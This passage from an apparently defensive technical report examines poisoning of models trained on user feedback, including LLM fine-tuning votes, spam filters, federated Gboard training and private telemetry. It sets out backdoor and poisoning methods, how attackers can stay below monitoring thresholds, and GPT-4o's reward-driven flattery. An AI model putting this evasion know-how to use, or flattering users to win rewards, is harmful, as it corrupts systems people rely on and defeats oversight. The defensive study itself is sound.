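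The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, it did not repeat the claims about invented animals or fake news. It gave poisoned answers in 16 percent of cases only when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure code was an exception. After 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with the planted security flaw in 60 percent of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already sometimes does than to overturn what it knows.

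Some of the gap between the two tests may come from the learning rate, which was five times as high for the models in the multiple-choice tests as for those in the open-ended tests. Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The results also depend on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effects were only 11 percent in the multiple-choice test and 5 percent in the open-ended test.

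The experiment was much simpler than a deployed product. The researchers constructed the attacker's votes and took the ordinary feedback from a public dataset. The model trained directly on the votes, with no account limits or filters. Even with a quota of 20 votes per account, an attacker could cast 200 votes from ten accounts, whose US phone codes would cost $2.60 in total. Much therefore depends on what the developer does with votes before training on them.

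Many developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then use it to score the main model's answers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) discusses an attack by Rando and Tramèr that corrupted such a model but may have required an impractical amount of poisoned data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) extends certificates to attackers who adapt while a model is still learning, and applies them to a reward model trained on helpfulness scores. That reward model was linear and far smaller than those in commercial use.

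### Deciding which feedback becomes a reward

The developer can choose which interactions are eligible for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first removed conversations that failed its privacy and safety checks. It then grouped similar prompts and kept only some from each group, which would probably thin out an attack that repeats one prompt hundreds of times. Meta also capped each character at 3 percent of the conversations to keep the training data varied. This cap doesn't limit how much data one user can supply, and an attacker could spread conversations over several characters.

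Safety checks on conversations matter even without an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. A system trained on this praise would learn to give such answers again.

Eligibility rules should cover prompts as well as votes. In one of Meta's experiments, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the model got no reward for using them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute the increase to the model copying the style of the conversation histories in the training prompts. An attacker might therefore have some influence by supplying conversations, even without voting.

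The second control is to combine feedback with other signals. Bursztein warns against letting feedback trigger punishment directly, and recommends checking that it is authentic and weighing it alongside other evidence. In Meta's system, the main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only as additional scores when selecting good answers to train on.

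Meta did this for reasons unrelated to attackers. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The rate of positive feedback also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict thumbs-ups from the type of use, regardless of the answer's quality.

OpenAI had similar trouble in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

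Combining signals limits how much an attacker who controls one of them can change the reward. Suppose the reward is 0.9A + 0.1V, where A is a score from annotators and V a score from users' votes, both between 0 and 1. An attacker who controls V completely can change an answer's reward by at most 0.1. If the annotators score the honest answer more than about 0.11 higher than another answer, the attacker can't make the other answer score higher overall. But if annotators see little difference between two answers, the votes determine which one gets the higher reward. This could happen with insecure code that works as well as secure code, unless the annotators know what to look for.

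A developer can also delay using feedback, for example by two weeks, and discard reports from accounts it closes in the meantime. This works for a spam filter but fits poorly with Cursor's method, which relies on responses to the version of the model now in training. Jain explains that the formula for adjusting the weights is correct only for actions sampled from that version.

Finally, the developer can give volunteered feedback less weight than answers to random requests, because an attacker can't control when those requests come or what they ask about. Suppose an attacker supplies 5 percent of the volunteered votes but makes up 0.1 percent of the people the developer might ask. If volunteered votes carry 30 percent of the total weight and requested ones 70 percent, the attacker's share of the total weight is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.57 percent. Automatic telemetry is harder to manipulate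 than volunteered feedback but easier than requested answers. Everyone who uses the feature contributes, so there is plenty of honest data, but an attacker can still choose how much to use the feature and on what.

### Monitoring who supplies the data

The developer can also use product logs to monitor the supply of training data. The simplest measure is the share that comes from the most active contributors, such as the top 200. Another is the effective number of contributors,

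N_eff = 1 / Σ s_i²,

where s_i is contributor i's share of the data. Economists use the inverse of this number to measure how concentrated a market is. If ten people contribute equally, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the effective number is 10. If one of them supplies half the data and the other nine split the rest, it falls to 3.6.

Two more measures are the mix of labels, such as the percentage of reports that are "not spam", and the share of data from new accounts. Suppose the 8.6 million honest reports in the earlier spam-filter example all arrive in one week. In an average week, 20 percent of reports are "not spam", with a standard deviation (the typical variation from week to week) of 0.5 percentage points. Accounts less than a month old send 2 percent of reports, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The table compares three attacks in which the attacker uses only new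 accounts and labels every report "not spam".

| Measure | Average week | 2 million reports from 200 accounts | 54,000 reports from 2,700 accounts | 250 reports from 13 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 200 most active accounts | 1.2% | 18.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Effective number of contributors | 29,100 | 5,000 | 29,500 | 29,100 |
| Reports from new accounts | 2.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
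| "Not spam" reports | 20.0% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

Every measure reveals the largest attack. The attack with 54,000 reports raises the "not spam" share by only one standard deviation, which happens in many ordinary weeks. It also slightly increases the effective number of contributors, because each fake account looks like a modest user. The share of new accounts rises by three standard deviations, but an attacker could avoid this by using older accounts. The attack with 250 reports has no visible effect on any measure.

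More generally, suppose the normal share of "not spam" reports is b and the developer investigates any rise of more than d. In an average week, an attacker can supply up to d/(1 − b) of all reports without triggering an investigation. If d is three standard deviations, or 1.5 percentage points, this is 1.5/80 = 1.9 percent, or about 164,000 reports. As with any limit on the share, the number of reports an attacker can supply grows as the product receives more reports.

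The developer should calculate the concentration measures before applying the quota. If they are calculated after a quota of 20 reports per account, the effective number of contributors is about 331,200 in an average week and about 331,300 after the largest attack, so the measure no longer reveals the attack. This is another reason to accept reports over the quota and discard them later.

Splitting the data into smaller groups makes monitoring more sensitive. Suppose one newsletter normally gets 400 reports a week, of which 20 percent are "not spam". Chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the developer investigates rises of more than 6 points, an attacker can hide only about 32 reports. Submitting all 250 reports would push the share to 51 percent. But a developer that monitors 10,000 newsletters this way would get about a dozen false alarms a week from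 chance alone, and more from real changes in the mail. An attacker could also stay below the limit for each newsletter by spreading a backdoor's trigger over many of them.

### Comparing models before release

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one, because monitoring the data cannot show what the model has learned. Both can process the same live traffic while users see only the old one's decisions, which he calls a dark launch. The developer can also run both on past traffic or try the new one on a fraction of users.

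Suppose the old and new versions of a spam filter usually disagree on 0.5 percent of messages after retraining, or 50,000 out of 10 million. If poisoning has made the new version accept a campaign of 20,000 spam messages that the old one would have blocked, the count rises to 70,000. The developer still needs people to review a sample of the disagreements, because the count does not show which version is right.

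Developers who release a model frequently also need to compare each new version with a fixed older one. At one release every five hours, a model can change more than 30 times in a week. If an attacker shifts 0.1 percent of its decisions each time, no single release looks unusual, but the total shift after a week could exceed 3 percent.

Two good chatbot answers can differ in every word, so developers look at how users react. Meta sent 10 percent of its traffic to the old model and 10 percent to the new one for seven days. GitHub's *The road to better completions* similarly says that improvements to Copilot must be statistically significant under real workloads. Cursor's cycle is much shorter than seven days, so Cursor could not run a test that long on every version before releasing the next.

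Meta's twelfth version shows why it helps to use two sources of data. Its reward model rated the new version's answers above the old one's in 70.7 percent of cases on prompts from users, but in only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to user traffic, and they now treat a large gap between the two rates, or an unusually high score, as a warning sign. An attacker who can influence only the user data might cause a similar gap.

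A golden dataset is a fixed set of curated examples that a new model must handle correctly before release. For a spam filter, Bursztein suggests a representative mix of attacks and normal content. People whom the developer trusts should choose and label the examples, or an attacker could poison the test as well. The labels also need to be reliable. Meta trained a reward model on labels from single annotators. On test items with one randomly chosen label, its accuracy was 60.2 percent, compared with 59.0 percent for a model without this training. On items where three annotators agreed, it was 71.0 percent compared with 66.8 percent, so the noisier test had hidden most of the improvement.

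Tests of this kind only find the problems they measure. Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran offline tests and a small A/B test. The results looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began a full rollback three days later.

A backdoor is even harder to find, because a comparison on live traffic reveals it only if someone uses the trigger during the test, and the attacker has no reason to use it before release. Even if 5 of the 10 million messages contained the trigger, they would add only 5 disagreements to the usual 50,000. A developer who checks 500 of those at random has about a 5 percent chance of seeing one. A golden dataset also misses the backdoor if none of its examples contain the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks can miss even simpler poisoning. When Hillel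 and colleagues put false claims directly into the training data, the model chose them in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

Running the old model on a sample of traffic after release would help somewhat, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger. The two models would then give different outputs on those inputs, unless the old one is also poisoned. The developer would have to pay for running both, and a trigger used only a few times could still be missing from the sample.

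### What the controls cost

Most of these controls slow down updates, and old data can be noticeably worse for training. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6 percent greater depth of engagement and reached slightly more users. Reward models also go out of date. A Meta reward model trained on data up to November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in a batch from late December with 61.9 percent accuracy, compared with 74.2 percent for a model whose training included data from that batch. These experiments do not show how much harm a delay of a few days would do, though it would probably be less.

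Like quotas, monitoring requires logs that link actions to accounts. The concentration measures need only a count for each account, so a developer could compute them and delete the rest. But to find the accounts behind a strange behaviour, or remove a bad source later, a developer must record who contributed each example. These records are themselves a risk when the examples contain private code. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* concerns an internal investigation at Cursor before SpaceX introduced its Grok Bot assistant in August 2026. An investigation does not establish that any data were misused, but keeping less data reduces the amount a company may have to investigate.

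A control that looks for sudden changes in feedback will sometimes block legitimate ones. If a popular newsletter changes owners and starts sending scams, thousands of people may report it within a day, and many may be new to reporting. A filter that ignores this surge will keep letting the scams through. Similarly, when a product launches in a new country, nearly all the feedback in the local language comes from new accounts. Giving those accounts less weight would delay improvements for the new users.

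## Federated learning, where the training data stay on users' devices

Federated learning avoids the privacy risk of logging users' examples, but the developer can't count how many examples each person contributes. Any quota has to instead limit how often a device takes part in training and how far it can move the model each time.

### One round of training

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, described the system that Google built for Android phones. Its uses include word suggestions in Gboard, Google's keyboard. Training proceeds in rounds:

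1. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server.
2. The server picks a few hundred of them at random and sends each the current model.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the new parameters and the old ones.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

An early Gboard model took 3,000 rounds over five days and learned from 600 million sentences by 1.5 million users.

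The basic method weights each phone's update by the number of examples used to compute it, but the server must rely on the phone to report that number. Suppose 999 phones truthfully report 100 examples each, and an attacker's phone claims 100,000. The attacker's update then gets about half the total weight. The server can prevent this by weighting all phones equally, but the attacker can still multiply the update by 1,000, which cancels the effect of averaging it with 999 others.

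Clipping removes that option. The server sets a maximum length M, where an update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It shrinks any longer update Δ to

Δ × min(1, M/‖Δ‖),

where ‖Δ‖ is the length. With M = 5, an update of (6, 8) has length 10 and becomes (3, 4). If n phones take part with equal weight, one phone can move the average by at most M/n. An attacker with A phones that each take part at most k times can therefore move the model directly by at most

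A × k × M/n

over the whole of training. This is the federated counterpart of A × c, the most that A accounts can add under a quota of c. It is a looser limit, because honest phones respond to each change in the model and may undo it or make it larger.

### How often the server picks an attacker

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes 10 million or more clients, with 100 to 1,000 picked per round, as realistic for mobile devices. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 phones out of 10 million, and the server picks 1,000 per round. A round then includes 0.1 of the attacker's phones on average. The chance that a round includes none is about (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 90.5 percent, so about 9.5 percent of rounds include at least one. Over 2,000 rounds, the server picks the attacker's phones about 200 times, which is 0.01 percent of the 2 million selections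 and the same as the attacker's share of phones.

The attacker also can't choose which rounds to join, and honest updates have about ten rounds to weaken the effect of each attack before the next. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise earlier experiments for assuming a fixed number of attackers in every round. In a simulation where 10 of 100 clients are picked per round, an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four into a round.

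If the server picks at random from all 10 million phones, a participation limit adds very little protection. The average phone takes part 0.2 times in 2,000 rounds, so a limit of one appearance per phone would remove only about 19 of the attacker's 200 appearances.

In practice the server can pick only phones that have checked in. Most people charge their phones at night, but an attacker can keep 1,000 phones plugged in and connected all day. If 50,000 honest phones are connected at any moment, the attacker's phones make up nearly 2 percent of the pool. They fill about 20 places per round and appear about 39,000 times in 2,000 rounds, or 39 times each.

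Limiting how often each phone can take part makes a large difference here. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an English Gboard model went through 8,616 rounds in 85 days, about 100 a day. At that speed, 2,000 rounds take 20 days. If each phone can take part only once every six days, it can appear at most four times, and the attacker's total falls from 39,000 appearances to 4,000, which is still 20 times as many as truly random selection would give.

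### The minimum gap in Gboard

Google introduced such a limit for privacy, because the fewer times a phone takes part, the less noise the developer has to add to hide its data. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a timer on each phone that blocks it from training again until a set period has passed. With a 24-hour timer, phones training a Spanish model waited at least 313 rounds before taking part again. With 4.21 million phones and 6,500 per round, the average wait can't exceed about 647 rounds, because the server would run out of eligible phones. Google later lengthened the timer for some models, as in the six-day example above.

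The timer that limits how often a phone takes part in training is weak protection against poisoning because it runs on the phone. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) likewise describes a rule in which each client records when it last took part. An attacker who has modified the software can ignore the rule, and the server can't easily check because participants are anonymous. To enforce the limit, the server needs either assurance that the phone runs genuine software or an anonymous credential that can be used only a fixed number of times.

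Daly and colleagues describe a newer system that Google now uses for Gboard. It moves the schedule to the server. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads them once. The server trains the model inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents the operator can't read. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log to see which programs may decrypt its data.

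The training program has all the uploads before it starts, so it can use each one equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of appearances per phone fell from 8 to 3, and the minimum gap between a phone's appearances rose from 561 rounds to 1,822.

The old system favoured phones that were available often or when few others were. For a Japanese model, it used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point in 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all evenly. Keeping a phone connected all day therefore no longer gets it used more often. An attacker would have to make extra uploads instead, so the important limit is on the number of uploads one party can make.

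The change may also help against poisoning in two other ways. Because the phone now sends data instead of an update, an attacker can supply false examples but can no longer send an arbitrary set of numbers to add to the model. A program inside the protected environment could also count the examples in each upload and apply an ordinary quota. Daly and colleagues tested the system for device coverage, privacy and typing quality, but not for resistance to attack.

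### Checking that phones are genuine

Google wanted people to take part anonymously, so it couldn't ask them to log in. Bonawitz and colleagues' 2019 system instead used Android's built-in attestation. The phone supplies a signed statement that the device and the app are genuine, and the server checks the statement before letting the phone join. This check should keep out simulated phones and apps that someone has altered to skip the timer.

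Attestation verifies a device's software and hardware, but not what someone types on it. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that content farms, where people operate many phones to manipulate online services, could use unmodified phones to steer a model, but their design didn't address this.

Attestation makes each extra identity more expensive. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a cheap phone costs about $25. A thousand phones would cost $25,000, whereas the phone codes for a thousand ordinary US accounts cost about $260. If the thousand phones make 200 appearances in total over 2,000 rounds, each appearance costs $125. An attacker who wants to alter updates directly must also break into each phone's operating system, avoid Android's security checks, and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. But someone who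 already runs a phone farm for other purposes avoids most of the purchase cost.

These obstacles are central to the case that federated learning is hard to poison. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the developer has already dealt with fake clients. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of them, the developer should improve attestation before using federated learning.

Some later systems use stronger forms of attestation. In Intel's OpenFL, clients train inside their own protected environments, and the server verifies which code produced an update before accepting it. In Google's new Gboard system, the attestation that Daly and colleagues describe proves to the phone what the server will do with the phone's data, but does not verify that the upload came from a real user.

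The entry requirements also exclude honest users. Google's 2019 system required devices to have a recent version of Android, at least 2 GB of memory and an unmetered connection, which most people in some countries rarely have.

### Clipping and weak noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping as a defence against a backdoor in 2019. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's 7s as 1s. Some honest clients held correctly labelled images of the same 7s, so their updates worked against the attack.

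Without a defence, the attack's success depended mainly on the attacker's share of the clients. The team compared a share of 3.3 percent, or one attacker per round, with 0.33 percent, or one attacker every ten rounds. The attack became less effective as the share fell below 1 percent.

The team then put one attacker in every round and assumed the attacker knew the clipping limit. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 largely prevented the backdoor and barely affected the model's accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a small amount of random noise to each parameter weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. The noise was much weaker than a useful privacy guarantee would require.

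A developer who copied the limit of 3 might not get the same protection, because the length of honest updates depends on the model and the data. Xu and colleagues chose a limit of 5 for a British English Gboard model after estimating the typical update length during training. The experiment also tested only some ways of attacking under a limit, and Sun and colleagues expected that better ones might exist. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list several later attacks in *SoK*. Some target inputs that honest clients rarely have, and others target parameters that honest training rarely changes. In both cases few honest updates counteract the attack, so even a small clipped update may have a lasting effect.

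### How many devices an attacker could control

An attacker who controls one in 30 clients would control about 333,000 phones in a population of 10 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered such shares unrealistic. They put the practical maximum at 0.1 percent of clients for an attacker who only supplies false data, and at 0.01 percent for one who breaks into devices and alters their updates. They based these figures on surveys and discussions with experts, not on observed attacks.

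The experiments tested attacks that make a model worse in general. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, false data at a share of 0.1 percent lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent under plain averaging, and altered updates at 0.01 percent lowered it to 82.9 percent. The same attacks on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, lowered accuracy from 85.4 percent to 85.3 percent with false data and 76.4 percent with altered updates. Results for a third dataset, FEMNIST, are harder to interpret because the paper's introduction and results section give different figures, with losses between 2 and 10 percentage points.

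Clipping kept the accuracy loss below one percentage point in most tests, even when the attacker controlled 1 percent of clients. It performed about as well as more elaborate methods, some of which compare every pair of updates. In a longer test, however, accuracy under clipping dropped by up to 5 points after 5,000 rounds of altered updates from 0.1 percent of clients, while two of the more elaborate methods showed no loss.

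Limiting how many examples each client trains on also worked well against false data. But in the older kind of system the server can't see how many examples a client has used, so this limit again depends on the client running genuine software.

Google trains separate Gboard models for different languages and regions, so an attack that requires a certain percentage of a model's phones can be easier than it sounds. Xu and colleagues estimate that the populations for these models range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. The table shows what the two shares of each population would cost at $25 per phone, excluding the cost of breaking into the devices.

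| Population | Phones for 0.01% | Cost | Phones for 0.1% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion phones, about all Gboard installations | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 1,000,000 | $25 million |
| 16.6 million phones, the largest single model | 1,660 | $41,500 | 16,600 | $415,000 |
| 0.8 million phones, the smallest single model | 80 | $2,000 | 800 | $20,000 |

For a language with few speakers, even a modest criminal group could control enough phones to reach the higher share. A developer should therefore calculate how many phones an attacker would need for each model, instead of relying on the product's total number of users.

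*XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, picked 1 percent of them per round, and varied the attacker's share from 1 to 30 percent. The damage grew with the share, and at high enough shares plain averaging produced a nearly useless model. But even the lowest share tested was 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for altered updates.

Chen and colleagues repeated known attacks under more realistic conditions, including devices selected at random and running at different speeds. They found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Results varied widely between datasets and from round to round, and several attacks either stopped working or noticeably harmed the model's normal performance. A backdoor that works in some rounds but not others is less useful to an attacker, who doesn't know which round's model the developer will release, but it is still a risk if the developer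 releases models often.

Few developers seem to have adopted the more elaborate defences. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compare, 11 offer no specific protection against poisoning. Plain averaging is the most common way of combining updates.

### Comparing updates

Clipping treats all updates alike, but a server that can see individual updates can also compare them. FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, looks for fake clients by how similar their updates are. It assumes that honest users' data differ, while fake clients with a common goal push the model in nearly the same direction. The server adds up each client's past updates, measures the angle between every pair of totals, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in almost the same direction.

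This suits a small group of clients who take part repeatedly, but is poorly suited to training on millions of phones. In the example with random selection, the average phone appears 0.2 times, so the server has almost no history to compare. Comparing updates within a round doesn't help much either, since only about 9 of the 2,000 rounds would contain two or more of the attacker's phones. The server also has to recognise returning clients, which conflicts with keeping them anonymous.

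Attackers can also make their clients less alike. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor attack that gives each malicious client a different part of the trigger. In another attack, malicious clients copy an honest client's update to give it too much influence. FoolsGold would presumably reduce the weight of the honest client along with the clients that copy it.

FLTrust compares each update with one that the developer trusts. As Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, explain, the developer collects a clean dataset of about 100 examples that resemble the clients' data. In each round the server trains on this dataset to produce its own update, then scores each client by

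t_i = max(0, cos θ_i),

where θ_i is the angle between the client's update and the server's. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by the scores.

Suppose four clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. Their scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so they receive 50, 37.5, 12.5 and 0 percent of the weight. The fourth could be a clumsy attacker. The third could be a more careful attacker or an honest person who writes in an unusual dialect, and FLTrust can't distinguish the two. FLTrust works best when clients' data are similar, which is unlikely for a keyboard app.

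Rassou and Gonzalez tried to fix this by sorting clients into groups with similar data. Each group applies FLTrust with its own trusted dataset, and a central server then combines the groups' updates. In their main tests, 100 clients formed ten groups. On CIFAR-10, their method did more than 50 percent better than FLTrust against two attacks that alter updates directly.

The new method did not help against label flipping, in which the attacker trains normally on examples with false labels. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust did better than all three versions of the new method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy was 87.8 percent with the new method, 88.1 percent with FLTrust and 89.4 percent with plain averaging. The differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. Label flipping is the attack that matters most if attestation works, because it needs only genuine software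 and false data.

The defences can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On wildlife photographs from three African reserves, plain averaging was more accurate than either defence with or without an attack, although these runs were short. Providing a trusted dataset for every group also adds work. When the researchers divided the original 100 examples among ten groups, accuracy on handwritten digits after the same training dropped from 96.3 to 78.8 percent.

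The limit could also be looser for clients whose past updates improved the model. A score for past improvement is a weak basis for a limit, though, because an attacker could inflate it. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single client could greatly raise its measured contribution by adding a few artificial examples of kinds it otherwise lacked. The model's accuracy stayed the same, and defences that look for unusual updates did not detect the change.

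### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Clipping and noise together can provide differential privacy for each user. This also limits poisoning, but k attackers can still make a result up to e^(kε) times as likely.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Suppose this behaviour has a 0.1 percent chance of arising by accident. With ε = 1, one attacker could multiply that chance by at most e, raising it to 0.27 percent. Five attackers could multiply it by at most e⁵, or about 148, raising it to 14.8 percent. With seven attackers, the calculated limit exceeds 100 percent, so it provides no guarantee.

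The guarantees in actual use are looser than this. Google states Gboard's in a variant of differential privacy with a budget called ρ, where a smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Daly and colleagues report ρ = 0.215 for their best English model, compared with 0.641 for the previous one. A standard formula converts this to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

where δ is a small extra allowance added to the limit on the probability. If δ is one in a million, ρ = 0.215 gives an ε of about 3.7, so a single attacker could make a result up to 39 times as likely. For k attackers who work together, ρ grows by a factor of k². Five attackers raise it to about 5.4 and ε to 22.6, for a factor of more than 6 billion. The formal guarantee is thus useful against one malicious phone at most.

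It may not cover even that phone, since the calculation assumes that every phone stays within its participation limit and that clipping always takes place. In the version of Gboard training that hides individual updates from the server, the phones do the clipping. This is enough for privacy, because an honest user's phone limits its own contribution, but an attacker's phone can skip the clipping.

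These formulas describe the worst case, so noise can help more than they guarantee. The weak noise that Sun and colleagues added would have given almost no formal protection, but it reduced the backdoor's success. A developer who wants to know whether noise stops poisoning will probably learn more from simulating attacks than from calculating ε.

### Hidden updates and the need to inspect them

An update can reveal something about the data used to compute it, so some systems use secure aggregation to show the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts.

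Suppose Alice's, Bob's and Carol's phones have updates of 2, 3 and 5. Alice and Bob share the random number 40, Alice and Carol share 17, and Bob and Carol share 9. Alice's phone sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59, Bob's sends 3 − 40 + 9 = −28, and Carol's sends 5 − 17 − 9 = −21. The random numbers cancel when the three results are added, leaving 10, the true sum of the updates. The server can't work out the individual updates from 59, −28 and −21.

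The full protocol also has to recover when phones drop out. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of phones, which limited the 2019 system to a few hundred phones at a time. Google therefore ran the protocol separately on groups of phones and added up the groups' sums.

The protocol hides attacks as well as private data. If Bob's phone sends an update of 3,000 instead of 3, the server receives a strange total but can't identify which phone caused it. It also can't clip Bob's update, compare it with others, or score it against a trusted one. The Gboard version handles only numbers within a fixed range, but that range has to be large enough for the entire group's sum, so one phone can shift the sum as far as all the honest phones together.

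Many developers avoid the conflict by not using secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues' comparison lists it for only four of the nine industrial platforms, and Google used it for just two of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe.

A developer who does use secure aggregation can still check each group's sum. Suppose 1,000 phones form five groups of 200. If every phone stays within the clipping limit M, no group's sum can be longer than 200 times M, so the server can shrink any longer sum to that length. One malicious phone can then spoil at most its own group's 20 percent of the round, rather than the whole round. Clipping each phone's update separately would reduce that to 0.1 percent. Smaller groups would limit the damage further but hide each person among fewer others.

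Cryptographic proofs are a more precise solution. Along with its hidden update, each phone would send a proof that the update's length is at most M, without revealing anything else about it. The server would leave out any update without a valid proof. Sun and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs existed, but that making them efficient enough for federated learning was still a research problem. One reason is that a proof of length has to cover every parameter in the update, and a Gboard model with a 20,000-word vocabulary has 4.4 million parameters. With 6,500 phones per round, the proofs would have to cover nearly 29 billion numbers each round.

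Even an efficient proof would only enforce clipping. It would not have stopped the backdoor that succeeded under a limit of 5, and it couldn't show that the phone's training data had not been poisoned.

In Google's newer system, a program in a protected environment can examine each phone's data in full, while the developer sees only the noisy result. Such a program could clip every contribution itself, cap the number of examples, or look for groups of near-identical uploads. Phones upload only if the program is in the public log, so attackers can read it too. The developer could still keep the exact thresholds secret, since the system lets a program load private settings when it runs.

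This depends on the protected hardware, which has known weaknesses, and so far Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. The developer also can't look at a suspicious upload to tell whether it came from an attacker or from someone who types unusually. Any check has to be automatic, and the developer has to choose it before the phones send their data.

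## Private telemetry, where noise or encryption hides each report

For many product decisions, a developer needs only a total, such as how many people typed a new word or how many browsers crashed on a certain site. The developer can collect such totals without using protected hardware or seeing any individual report. Each device can add random noise to its answer before sending it, or split the answer between two organisations. Adding noise makes poisoning easier because it lets a dishonest device count as more than one person. Splitting the answer can prevent this if the organisations' servers check each report.

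### How private totals reach a product

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017) describes a system that collects noisy reports from iPhone and Mac users who opt in. The system found words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary, such as "bruh" and "Despacito", which Apple uses to keep autocorrection up to date. It also counts emojis to improve emoji suggestions, and identifies websites that drain the battery. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, mention similar systems that Google used to collect data on Chrome users' home pages and Microsoft used to collect data on app use in Windows 10. They warn that an attacker could make a phishing page appear to be a popular choice of home page.

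*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a use closer to model training. A language model writes many artificial emails, and Apple sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and returns a noisy vote for the closest match. Apple can then use the most popular artificial emails to train or test features such as email summaries. An attacker can vote for an unusual email but can't add one, so the likely damage is a skewed mix of topics. The keyboard system is more exposed, because any string that enough devices report can become a new word.

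### Randomised response

The simplest noisy method is randomised response, which the coin-flip survey about drug use in the introduction also used. Suppose a developer wants to know how many browsers crashed on a site:

1. Each browser looks up its true answer, "yes" or "no".
2. It sends the true answer with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1).
3. The server counts the "yes" reports and corrects the total for the flipped answers.

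This satisfies local differential privacy, so called because each device adds its own noise. If T of n browsers crashed, the server receives about Y = Tp + (n − T)q "yes" reports. Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (Y − nq) / (p − q).

With ε = 1, p is about 73.1 percent. If 100,000 of a million browsers crashed, the server receives about 315,200 "yes" reports. It subtracts the 268,900 it would expect if no browser had crashed, leaving about 46,200. Dividing by p − q = 0.462 gives 100,000.

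Now suppose an attacker adds a fake browser that always sends "yes". Y and n both rise by 1, so the estimate rises by

(1 − q) / (p − q) = e^ε / (e^ε − 1).

That is about 1.6 people at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy flips more answers, so the server has to scale up the remaining signal, which also scales up false reports. The table shows the effect of adding 10,000 fake browsers to the million honest ones. The last column gives the standard deviation that the flips alone cause in the estimate.

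| ε | Chance of sending the true answer | Weight of one fake "yes" | Added by 10,000 fake browsers | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
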